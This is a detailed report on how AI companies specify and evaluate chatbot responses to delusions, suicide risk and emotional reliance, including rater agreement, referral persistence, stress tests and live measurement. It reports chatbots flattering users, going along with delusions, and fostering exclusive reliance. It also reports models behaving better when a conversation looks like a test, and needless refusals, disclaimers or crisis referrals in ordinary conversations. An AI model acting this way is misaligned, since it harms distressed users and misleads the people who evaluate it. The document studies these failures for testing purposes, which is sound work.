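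OpenAI wants ChatGPT to respond to delusions by affirming what users feel without affirming or escalating an ungrounded belief that might lead to distress. In one example, a user calmly remarks that newscasters can read their thoughts. The approved answer notes that minds can find patterns in coincidences and asks about times when the newscasters said nothing related to the user's thoughts. In another, the user is stressed and asks why the newscasters are targeting them. The approved answer suggests talking to a clinician or someone they trust, and gives a crisis line in case the user feels unsafe. OpenAI marks the first answer down if the model gives it to the second user, because it does not address the user's distress.

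OpenAI's examples differ on how firmly to contradict a delusion. In the Model Spec, ChatGPT tells a stressed user only that it can't say why newscasters would single them out. In a sample reply the company published the same day, ChatGPT tells a frightened user, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." Neither reply endorses the user's belief, but a grader who wanted a clear denial would fail the first.

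ChatGPT should also respond to indirect signs of suicide risk when the context strongly suggests danger. One of OpenAI's examples is the message "Maybe everyone would be better off if I just went away for good". In another, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy an ordinary object that could be used for self-harm. ChatGPT would break the rule by naming a shop, even if it began with a sympathetic sentence.

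ChatGPT may be warm with users but must not suggest that it has an exclusive bond with them. If a user wants to stop talking to their friends because they never understand, ChatGPT can acknowledge the frustration and ask whether the user has told the friends about it. It must not agree that people are disappointing and offer itself as a replacement.

Under OpenAI's guidance on mental-health conversations, a chatbot should not diagnose the user, offer unrealistic reassurance, change the subject or quit the conversation. One answer that OpenAI marks as a violation is little more than "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one" and the number of a crisis line. The approved answer also gives crisis lines, but only after responding to what the user said. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) later added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17.

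### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic relies less on worked examples. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out the company's intentions for its model, generally favors judgment over strict rules. It argues that training even a narrow habit can change a model's broader character. For example, if Claude were trained to follow the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" even when this did not serve the person, it might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the user.

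Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should consider a user's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic or sycophantic. They consider reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. When someone depends on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other people or resources to turn to. Askell and Carlsmith also list faults of excessive caution, including needless disclaimers, moralizing and poor answers to psychological questions.

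Claude should by default refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever instructions it has from the business deploying it. Under its protocol on suicidal ideation, Anthropic trains Claude to respond with empathy, refer users to trained people and encourage contact with those they trust. Separate automated systems look for signs of risk and trigger a banner with local crisis services, provided through a partner, ThroughLine. The banner can also appear when someone is worried about another person or is writing fiction centered on suicide.

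Askell and Carlsmith concede that relying on a model's judgment makes it somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate. A tester can check fairly easily whether a reply contains a crisis number, but deciding whether the reply was paternalistic is much harder, and two careful testers may well disagree.

### A hard case: the business plan

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has discovered the law behind all markets and that history chose him to find it. He is cheerful, mentions no problems and asks only for help with the financial section of his business plan.

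Under OpenAI's rules, the chatbot must not confirm the discovery if the belief might lead to distress. The rules are less clear on whether it should write the financial section. The closest example in the Model Spec is a user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep, speaks of universal truths and asks only for cheap flights to Iceland the next day. In the approved answer, the chatbot points out the lack of sleep and the impulsive decision, encourages rest and a talk with a professional or loved one, and does not list any flights. The man with the business plan has shown grandiosity but no sleeplessness or urgency, so the gentle questioning in the calm newscaster example may suit him better.

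The constitution has no matching example, but its principles probably support helping him. Claude should respect his right to make decisions about his own life, and it may voice a concern while still doing the work. It must also be honest, so it can't spare his feelings by calling the plan promising. If Claude decides to leave part of the work undone, it should tell him rather than quietly produce a weaker version.

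An answer that fits both sets of rules might be: "I can help you lay out the costs and revenue. I don't see evidence yet for a law behind all markets, so I'd leave it out of the forecasts. How have you tested it? You also sound very charged up. Have you been sleeping?"

The question about sleep is debatable. Most people with inflated business plans are not ill, and some would find it insulting, but leaving it out could mean missing the start of a manic episode. If he answers that he has been awake for three nights and is about to wire his savings to a supplier, his case is much closer to the Iceland one, and under either company's rules the plan should wait. A company could test this by writing several versions of the conversation that differ in one detail, such as sleep or money, with a desired answer for each.

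### What the clinicians contribute

Written rules leave gaps like this one, and OpenAI asks clinicians to help fill them. It has a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries. More than 170 of them supported the 2025 work by writing ideal answers, analyzing and rating the models' responses, or advising on the general approach. Some also compared the new model with older ones.

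The clinicians who scored responses agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether an answer was desirable. This sounds respectable, but two people who guessed would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two clinicians each call a share b of the answers desirable, then p_e = b² + (1 − b)².

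At 74 percent agreement, the middle of OpenAI's range, kappa depends on how often each clinician calls an answer desirable. If each calls half the answers desirable, chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.24 / 0.50 = 0.48. If each calls 80 percent desirable, chance agreement rises to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.06 / 0.32, or about 0.19. The table breaks down 100 answers in each case.

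| Share called desirable | Both approve | They split | Both object | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37 | 26 | 37 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 67 | 26 | 7 | 0.19 |

In the 80 percent case, 33 answers draw an objection from at least one clinician, but only seven draw one from both. Most of the agreement is about good answers, whereas a safety test is meant to find bad ones. The problem grows as models improve. If clinicians called 85 percent of answers desirable, 74 percent agreement would be no better than chance.

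OpenAI describes the reliability as "fair" but gives neither kappa nor the share of answers that clinicians approved. On a common scale for kappa, 0.19 would be slight agreement and 0.48 moderate. Kappa can also be low simply because there were few bad answers for clinicians to agree on, so it is best to publish both figures. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) did so in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* when they checked an AI grader against a human rater. The two agreed on 90.9 percent of judgments, and kappa ranged from 0.68 to 0.88 across ten kinds of judgment.

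### Why experts disagree

More training might not make raters agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers from four chatbots on eight qualities, such as empathy and likelihood of harm. The psychiatrists first practiced with the scales together for 90 minutes, but the reliability of a single rater's scores still ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, on a measure where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers to users with hallucinations, suicidal thoughts, self-harm or delusions, and least about answers on ADHD.

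Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed about what a good answer should do. The first asked mainly whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed those that could not. The second wanted answers that would lead people to seek help, and objected to a safe reply "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". The third gave weight to culture and wanted the chatbot to state that it was an AI and not a professional. This psychiatrist gave 92 percent of the answers a 2 out of 5 on the criterion that covered such limits. The first psychiatrist, who thought that suggesting professional help was enough, gave many of the same answers a 4.

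Three psychiatrists are too few to represent their profession, and reliability figures fall when ratings cluster, as they did here on some scales. But poor agreement also occurs outside chatbot evaluation. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

A safety score based on clinicians' ratings depends partly on which clinicians gave them. The most lenient psychiatrist in the study gave an average rating of 4.19 out of 5, and the strictest gave 3.64. If the lenient one had rated a new model and the strict one its predecessor, the new model would have seemed about half a point better even if the two were equally good. Having the same clinicians rate both versions, without knowing which is which, removes much of this error.

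Averaging clinicians' ratings does not remove their disagreement about aims. A warmer personality might earn a higher score from a psychiatrist who worries about people closing the chat and a lower one from a psychiatrist who wants clear limits, and the average could stay the same. The average can also reflect a standard that none of the raters holds. Jafari and colleagues found that the amount of disagreement varied with the chatbot. GPT-5's answers divided the psychiatrists most over limits, and Grok-4's over empathy. A company therefore cannot assume that clinicians who agreed about the old personality will agree about the new one. It should report the spread of their ratings along with the average, and be cautious about small gains in the average.

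### When to refer someone to human help

The sharpest dispute is about referral. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 line in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Referral has some support in clinical practice. Nepal and colleagues compare it with programs such as Question, Persuade, Refer, which train laypeople to ask openly about suicide, persuade the person to get help and connect them with a service. The layperson is not supposed to become the main source of support.

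*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that scripted disclaimers and automated referrals can feel like rejection, and that ending a supportive conversation abruptly may leave a severely distressed person alone. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had turned to chatbots in a crisis, describes one who grew frustrated because the chatbot mostly kept telling them to call a helpline, and who went to sleep without calling. Respondents were generally willing to accept help but wary of human services. Experts interviewed for the same study saw some value in venting to a chatbot, but warned against having chatbots simply copy what therapists do.

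Clinicians have mixed views of chatbots that decline to engage or that redirect the user. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals about such refusals. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, professionals rated them 4.07 on average, close to the neutral midpoint, and users rated them 3.64. The two groups together rated the long-term effects at 4.07 and the short-term effects at 3.49, which suggests they thought a refusal could hurt at first without doing lasting damage. In interviews, professionals cautioned that users may expect more support than a chatbot is designed to give, and both groups wanted chatbots to explain their limits early. The survey was small, and its cases came from news stories and Reddit posts that were mostly negative.

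The audit by Nepal and colleagues, three of whom work in psychiatry, suggests that both camps are partly right. The researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every referral with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". In 99.7 percent of conversations, the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply. The chatbots differed widely in how they replied to the refusals. The table shows how often five of them did certain things in those replies.

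| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Asked what stood in the way of getting help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 1.6% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 0.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.5% | 79.9% | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Gemini kept repeating the referral, as the critics describe. Claude Opus 5.5 kept talking with the user and asked about safety every time, but almost never urged outside help in reply to a refusal. When the simulated user later changed the subject, Claude Opus 5.5 recommended outside help again in 76 percent of its conversations. Across the 17 chatbots, those that stopped referring sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support, as supporters of referral fear. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer one stopped referring sooner, and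 in the two OpenAI pairs persistence fell by about half. The researchers could not tell why. They tested the models without the companies' system prompts, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

Nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be in encouraging someone to seek human help. Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people call when a search engine shows them a crisis line, and that the most unwell people are often the most reluctant to look for support. Companies should therefore expect a first refusal. The researchers suggest asking the person what is stopping them, as training programs for laypeople do, though no one has tested whether this works when a chatbot does it. It would at least let the chatbot continue the conversation without giving up on human help. Existing laws and evaluation frameworks do not specify what should follow a refusal, and a test that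 scored only the first reply would have passed nearly all of the 2,550 conversations.

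## Testing a new version before release

Companies test a new version with offline evaluations, which use prepared or simulated conversations instead of live ones. The simplest tests use single messages, and the most elaborate follow a simulated person through dozens of exchanges. Another model, called a grader, usually scores the answers against written rules, since clinicians could hardly read thousands of conversations for every update.

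### Single messages

In December 2025, Anthropic published scores for a test in which Claude answers a single message about suicide or self-harm, with no earlier conversation. The messages are synthetic and fall into three groups: clearly dangerous requests, harmless ones such as questions about research on suicide prevention, and ambiguous ones such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of the clearly dangerous requests, Sonnet 4.5 to 98.7 percent and Haiku 4.5 to 99.3 percent. The figure for Opus 4.1, from the previous generation, was 97.2 percent. None of the four refused more than 0.075 percent of the harmless requests.

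Such a test costs little to run, and a company can repeat it word for word on every version. It should catch a major failure, such as a retrained model that starts giving out dangerous information on request. It is less useful for comparing models that already perform decently. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 score 1.4 points apart on this test, but 30 points apart on Anthropic's test with longer conversations.

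A single test message also leaves out everything the user said earlier. In 2026, when Anthropic announced a $5 million grant program for independent research on user wellbeing, it gave the example of someone who asks about losing weight. Advice on balanced meals and exercise is reasonable for most people, but it may harm a user who has described a history of disordered eating. Both users can send the same request, so a grader who sees only that message can't tell whether the advice is appropriate.

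### Why length matters

In August 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, it said, ChatGPT might give a crisis line number when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI was also looking for ways to make a model respond appropriately when someone mentions suicide in one chat and then starts another.

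OpenAI did not explain the mechanism, and there may be several. A model reads the whole conversation before each reply, including its own earlier replies, and tends to continue in the same vein, so after thirty flattering messages it is likely to write another. Users also pressure the model, which may be why nearly all the sycophancy failures cited in Pulipaka and colleagues' simulations came after the first reply. Some conversations also start out harmless and may not show the first sign of danger until, say, the fortieth message.

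Long test conversations matter even more when a company has just changed its chatbot's personality. A slightly warmer manner may not visibly change the first reply, but over an evening it could lead a user to disclose more, argue less and put off calling a friend. The new version would then be responding to a different conversation from the one the old version would have had.

### Fixed conversations

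In a static test, the new model writes the next reply in an existing conversation, and the grader scores only that reply. OpenAI added static tests for mental health and emotional reliance in October 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built them around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests.) The score, not_unsafe, is the share of replies, from 0 to 1, that do not break OpenAI's policy.

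Static tests allow a clean comparison because both versions respond to the same conversation. They can also start at the difficult point, such as thirty messages in, without simulating the earlier messages.

A test built from an old model's failures can exaggerate how much a new model has improved. Suppose two equally safe models each go wrong in 5 percent of conversations, but in different ones. On a test made up entirely of the first model's failures, the first model would score near 0 and the second near 1. On OpenAI's mental-health set, the score rose from 0.273 for the August 2025 model to 0.926 for the October one. Some of that rise may come from this effect, if the August model supplied many of the failures. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic, and the same caution should apply to the size of an improvement.

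A static test also cannot show where the new model would have taken the conversation, because the model did not write the earlier replies. The score does not reflect whether the new personality would have calmed the user or encouraged them by the fifth message.

### Simulated users

In a dynamic test, another model plays the user and responds to each of the chatbot's replies. OpenAI introduced such tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm before it launched GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the simulated users as realistic but adversarial, meaning they are designed to draw out bad answers. The company had found that scores on some of its older tests were too close to the maximum to guide further improvement.

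A static test gives every version of the chatbot the same prepared message, whereas a simulated user responds to what each version says. Suppose the simulated user believes that a neighbor is signaling to him with the porch light, and has instructions to mention it only in passing. One version asks how he has been sleeping, and he admits to four nights awake. A chattier version praises him for being observant, and he moves on to a plan for confronting the neighbor. By the tenth message, the second version has a much harder conversation to handle, partly because of its own replies.

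In a static test, the grader judges only the final reply. In OpenAI's dynamic tests, it checks every reply, and the not_unsafe score is the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with policy. GPT-5.3 Instant scored worse on self-harm than the previous version by this measure, although OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers when it tested the model with live users.

Dynamic tests can catch failures that build up slowly, but their results depend more on chance. One version may get a more talkative simulated user, or one who drops the delusion halfway. Testers can reduce this effect by running the same user profiles many times on each version. Transluce, an independent evaluator that simulated more than 50,000 such conversations in 2026, points out that live use never allows this comparison, because no two real users have the same conversation.

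### What a per-message score means

Suppose a new version scores 0.967 in a dynamic test. It would be easy to read this as one bad conversation in thirty, but the score counts messages. If violations were independent of one another, the chance that a conversation contains none would be

P = sⁿ

where s is the score per message and n is the number of messages the chatbot writes. For 20 messages, a score of 0.967 gives about 51 percent, so nearly half of the conversations would contain at least one violation. A score of 0.901 gives about 12 percent. In conversations of 50 messages, even the better model would stay free of violations only 19 percent of the time.

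Real violations probably cluster in fewer conversations than the formula predicts. Some simulated users are much harder to answer well than others, and once a model has agreed that the porch light carries a message, its next reply is based partly on that agreement. The table gives the share of 20-message conversations without any violation under four assumptions.

| Score per message | Violations spread as widely as possible | Independent violations | Ten violations in each affected conversation | Every message bad in each affected conversation |
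|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.967 | 34% | 51% | 93% | 97% |
| 0.901 | 0% | 12% | 80% | 90% |

A score of 0.967 could therefore mean that two thirds of conversations contain one violation, or that one in thirty contains violations throughout. A model with a lower score can even have far more conversations without violations than a model with a higher score, if its violations come ten to a conversation and the other model's are independent. But it would do much more harm to users in the conversations that did have violations. A company could clear this up by publishing, next to the score, the share of conversations with at least one violation and the average number of violations in those.

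Easy messages also inflate the score. If five of a chatbot's 20 replies come at dangerous moments and its only mistake is in one of those five, it scores 0.95 despite failing at a fifth of the dangerous moments.

These percentages don't estimate what happens to ordinary users, because most real conversations don't involve suicide or delusions, and users rarely try to make the chatbot fail.

### Continuing real conversations that went wrong

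Anthropic has a stress test that uses real conversations instead of messages a model wrote to simulate a user. Users shared these conversations anonymously through Claude's feedback button. They involve mental-health struggles or thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and the replies came from older Claude models, which sometimes handled the situation badly. Testers give the conversation to a newer model as if it had written those replies, a technique known as prefilling, and have it continue. Because the model tends to stay consistent with the earlier dialogue, it has trouble changing direction.

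The table compares the results with those of two other Anthropic tests on suicide and self-harm. The multi-turn test uses longer conversations of varying severity. It checks, among other things, whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing.

| Appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message, clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
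| Multi-turn conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continued real conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The three models have almost the same single-message scores, but in the continued conversations Opus 4.1 failed nearly two times in three and Opus 4.5 about one time in eleven. Opus 4.5 also did better in the continued conversations, which Anthropic describes as the harder test, than on the multi-turn test. The two tests may set different standards for a pass, so comparing models within a row is safer than comparing scores down a column.

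New models do sometimes continue chats that began with an older one, as when existing chats moved from GPT-5.1 to newer models. But the stress test does not measure how likely a model is to get into trouble by itself. People who send feedback may also differ from those who never do, and someone absorbed in a delusion may see nothing to report.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for sycophancy, and the scores were much lower. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10 percent of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 percent and Haiku 4.5 in 37 percent. This time the testers used a broad set of older conversations without selecting the bad ones. The low scores are harder to interpret because some conversations may have needed little correction. Anthropic still saw significant room for improvement.

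Anthropic attributed the differences to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, but found that this could sometimes feel excessive to the user. It toned this down in Opus 4.5 and thinks the change probably explains that model's lower score. If so, changing the model's manner made it considerably worse at recovering from a sycophantic conversation. The two models also differ in other ways, so the 27-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of this change.

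### One model as user, another as judge

Anthropic's automated behavioral audit resembles a dynamic test, but it scores the whole conversation. One Claude model, the auditor, plays out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges with the model under test. Another model, the judge, grades the transcript for traits such as sycophancy or encouragement of delusions, and people spot-check the grades. With the full transcript, the judge can detect a pattern that no single message would reveal, such as praise that grows a little with every reply.

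Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70 to 85 percent lower than Opus 4.1 on both traits, where lower is better. These figures are relative, so an 80 percent fall could mean going from 10 bad conversations in 100 to 2 in 100, or from 10 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Only the first would make much difference to users. Anthropic had already considered Opus 4.1's sycophancy very low.

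Anthropic has released a version of its auditing tool, Petri, as free software, so outsiders can run the same audit on any model they have access to. When Anthropic ran it in November 2025, the Claude 4.5 models showed less sycophancy than all the other leading models of the time.

Opus 4.5 did very well in these audits but did worst of the three models in the sycophancy stress test. Anthropic's explanation fits both results, because a model that is less inclined to push back may avoid flattery in conversations it handles from the start, yet go along with flattery already present in one it takes over. Anthropic would have missed this weakness if it had run only the audits.

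### MentalHealthBench

The tests described so far check mainly for danger. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argues that the field has concentrated on emergencies and on broad, predefined criteria, leaving too little known about how models handle the rest of mental health. People also ask chatbots about difficult relationships, everyday stress and how to support someone else. OpenAI developed the benchmark, a shared set of test material, with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts and published it on 23 September 2026.

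OpenAI's MentalHealthBench contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief. The conversations range from non-acute situations to emergencies, and the users include teenagers, adults and caregivers. The experts involved came from 22 countries, and the answers are graded against 5,262 weighted criteria, a little over four per conversation on average.

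Weighted criteria can reward a good answer, whereas not_unsafe records only whether the answer avoids being unsafe. Suppose a woman asks how to talk to her brother, who has stopped leaving his flat and has given away his dog. An invented set of criteria might award five points for asking whether he has spoken of wanting to die, three for suggesting words she could use tonight and two for not diagnosing him from a distance. A kind, practical answer that meets the last two criteria but never mentions suicide would get five points out of ten, yet it might well pass not_unsafe because nothing in it is harmful.

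A total score based on many criteria can hide a change in behavior. HealthBench, an OpenAI test of general health advice, uses criteria written for each conversation. On one variant of it, OpenAI reported similar totals for GPT-5.3 Instant (95.3 percent) and GPT-5.2 Instant (95.8 percent). But the newer model, which OpenAI had designed to give fewer caveats, scored 10.1 points lower on seeking context before referring someone elsewhere and 4.4 points higher on seeking context when important information was missing. Anyone checking a new personality would want to see those two changes before the total.

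OpenAI now runs MentalHealthBench alongside its dynamic tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, lists only the dynamic tests under mental health. Two OpenAI documents from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), list both.

### Unreliable graders

Much of *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic's 2026 advice for its grant applicants, concerns how such tests go wrong. It recommends checking graders against human experts, publishing how often they agree, and reading a sample of transcripts by hand. It also warns against letting a model grade itself or related models.

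When violations are rare, even a fairly good grader can make an increase in them hard to detect. Suppose it misses one bad answer in five and wrongly flags one good answer in twenty. If 2 percent of a model's answers are bad, the grader flags 6.5 percent, and three quarters of those are false alarms. If the next version gives twice as many bad answers, the flagged share rises only to 8 percent. On the published scale, the score would fall from 0.935 to 0.920, a change that would look like noise even though bad answers had doubled.

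Actual graders may do better or worse than this. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, the automated judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3 percent of reviewed cases (kappa 0.667) and disagreed in the other one in six. That compares reasonably well with the agreement among the psychiatrists who rated chatbots for Jafari and colleagues, though the tasks were different.

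Changing a chatbot's personality could also change the grader's errors. A grader that clinicians checked on a dry, cautious model may score a warm one too highly because its sympathetic phrases resemble those in the approved answers. Clinicians could detect this by rating a fresh sample of responses from each version without knowing which version wrote them.

### Simulated patients and artificial conditions

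Simulated users are useful for testing only to the extent that they resemble people in distress. Real users may hint at something and take it back, stop writing for a day, or return in a different mood. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) note that safety tests rely mainly on small simulated sets, and that nobody knows how closely these match the language of real use. They compared such tests with 20,000 real conversations. Most of these researchers work for Slingshot AI, which has an interest in how the field measures safety. In its guidance, Anthropic similarly asks testers to validate their simulations against real patterns of use. Transluce did this in part, using anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude.

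The choice of scenario can determine a test's result. Nix reported in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (October 2026) on new research that found chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. Nepal and colleagues found a referral in almost every first reply, but their simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts outright. The referral rate could be much lower for users who are vaguer about what is wrong.

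Test conditions may also differ from the product. Anthropic ran its December 2025 tests without Claude's system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies. This is a sensible way to study a model, but Anthropic's later guidance tells testers not to use the developer interface to measure risk in a consumer chatbot. A test without the system prompt would also miss any personality change made through that prompt, such as OpenAI's January 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant. With special access from three developers, Transluce found that the consumer apps were generally no safer than the developer versions, apart from the banners that point users to crisis resources. This suggests that tests without the system prompt do not greatly overstate a product's safety, but a company that changes its prompt still needs to test the new one.

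### Saturation and sample size

Testers call a test saturated when it has become so easy that leading models all score about the same. A saturated test can still detect a severe drop in performance, which is a reason to keep running it, but it helps little in choosing between two candidates. OpenAI had moved from its standard tests to harder ones for this reason before it added the dynamic tests. Changing tests also makes old and new scores hard to compare, so a company cannot say whether a model from late 2026 is safer than one from early 2025 unless it runs both on the same material.

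Small samples can also miss problems. Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests and at least 1,000 for simpler single-message ones. If a model handles 86 of 100 conversations well, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about seven points either way. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 86 to 80 percent, a tester would need roughly 600 conversations with each version, or fewer if both versions are tested on the same ones. A hundred conversations on the right subject will reveal a failure like that of April 2025, but not reliably a gradual decline over several updates.

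### Models that notice a test

A model may behave better when a conversation looks like a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most evaluations cover too little, do not represent real use and are generally recognizable as tests. They instead start with real conversations with an earlier model, stripped of identifying details. They keep the opening of each conversation unchanged and have the new model write the next reply, then use many such replies to estimate how often it will misbehave after release.

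OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations with a new model. In trials with GPT-5 models, it correctly predicted whether errors would become more or less common 92 percent of the time, according to The Decoder. The paper presents the method as an addition to targeted tests, and it can hardly replace them for mental health. If one conversation in a thousand involved a person in crisis, a company would have to replay 100,000 to get 100 relevant cases. As in static tests, the users' messages also don't adapt to the new model. People wrote them to the old one, and might have written something different to a new personality.

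### Counting unnecessary alarms

A chatbot that answered every sad remark with a crisis number would do well on many safety tests. Companies therefore also need to measure over-intervention, which means treating an ordinary conversation as a crisis or refusing to give safe help. OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to connect warning signs across a conversation "without overreacting in ordinary conversations". In its guidance, Anthropic asks testers to count both harmful answers and needless refusals, and to report results separately for mild and severe cases.

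The ratio of false alarms to correct ones depends on how rare real crises are. Suppose two conversations in a thousand involve someone at risk, and a model recognizes 95 percent of them but also raises the alarm in 1 percent of ordinary conversations. In 100,000 conversations, it would raise 190 correct alarms and 998 false ones, or about five false alarms for every correct one. In a test with equal numbers of risky and harmless conversations, the same model would raise about one false alarm for every 95 correct ones.

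Refusal rates do not show how often a chatbot suggests help that the user does not need. Anthropic's single-message test counts the harmless requests that Claude refuses, but a chatbot can answer a question in full and still add an unnecessary helpline number. To catch this, a company has to include messages about ordinary grief, gloomy fiction and bad days at work in its tests, and give the grader a rule for when a referral is out of place.

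## Live measurement and the decision to release

Offline tests are hard on purpose, so a model's failure rate on them does not show how often real users get a bad answer. To find that out, a company has to measure the model in live conversations, where bad answers are very rare. It can do this during an A/B test, when a small share of users already has the new version, and again after launch.

### How many people show signs of crisis

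In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often the three risks appear in ChatGPT conversations.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

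OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users by September 2026. If the earlier shares still held, about 700,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 1.5 million would give explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about the same number would seem unusually attached to the chatbot. These groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people twice. The estimates are based on what people write to ChatGPT. They are not diagnoses, and they don't show whether ChatGPT contributed to the symptoms.

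A single message can put someone in the weekly count, so the shares of users are larger than the shares of messages. For psychosis and mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages. The average person in this group therefore sends about one seventh as many messages with signs of psychosis or mania as the average ChatGPT user sends in total. If the average user sends 21 messages a week, the average person in this group sends three with such signs. A reviewer who read messages at random would almost never find one of these, and would not see the person's other messages from that week.

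### Why most alarms are false

No company can have clinicians read a billion people's messages, so software has to pick out the relevant ones. Its recall is the share of relevant messages it finds, and its precision is the share of flagged messages that are relevant. OpenAI acknowledges a trade-off between the two and accepts some false alarms to find enough of the real cases.

Take a detector with 99 percent recall that wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of other messages. If 1 message in 10,000 is relevant, which is OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania, a million messages contain 100 relevant ones, and the detector finds 99 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the remaining 999,900. In general,

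precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of relevant messages, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. Here precision is 99 / 1,099, so the detector is right about 9 percent of the time.

A company that simply counted flags would overestimate the problem elevenfold. It can correct for this if it knows how often the detector errs:

p = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

But the correction is extremely sensitive to f. Suppose the true false-alarm rate is 0.09 percent and the company believes it is 0.1 percent. The detector then flags about 999 messages per million, slightly fewer than the 1,000 false alarms the company expects, so the corrected estimate is zero. An error of 0.01 percentage points has removed every real case from the estimate. OpenAI probably had this kind of error in mind when it warned that small differences in measurement could change its figures significantly.

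Having people check a sample of the flagged messages shows directly what share of flags are right. Recall is much harder to check. In the example, the detector misses one relevant message per million, and a sample of the unflagged messages would be very unlikely to include it. Real detectors probably miss far more, especially when people only hint at what is wrong, so the man whose resignation letter mentions Sunday might never be counted.

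### What an A/B test can detect

A release decision depends on how often the model answers badly, as well as how often the subject comes up. In its October 2025 announcement, OpenAI estimated that the new GPT-5 model gave about 65 percent fewer undesired answers than the August version in live conversations about mental health and in those about self-harm, and about 80 percent fewer in those about emotional reliance. These figures are relative, so without the underlying rates a reader can't tell how many bad answers remained.

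An invented rate will do to show the difficulty. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in about 500 of every million messages. If a model answers 1 percent of those badly, it gives five bad answers per million messages overall. Now suppose that a new version gives six, a rise of 20 percent. The number of messages needed from each version is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

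where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of bad answers. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. With rates of 5 and 6 per million, n is about 86 million.

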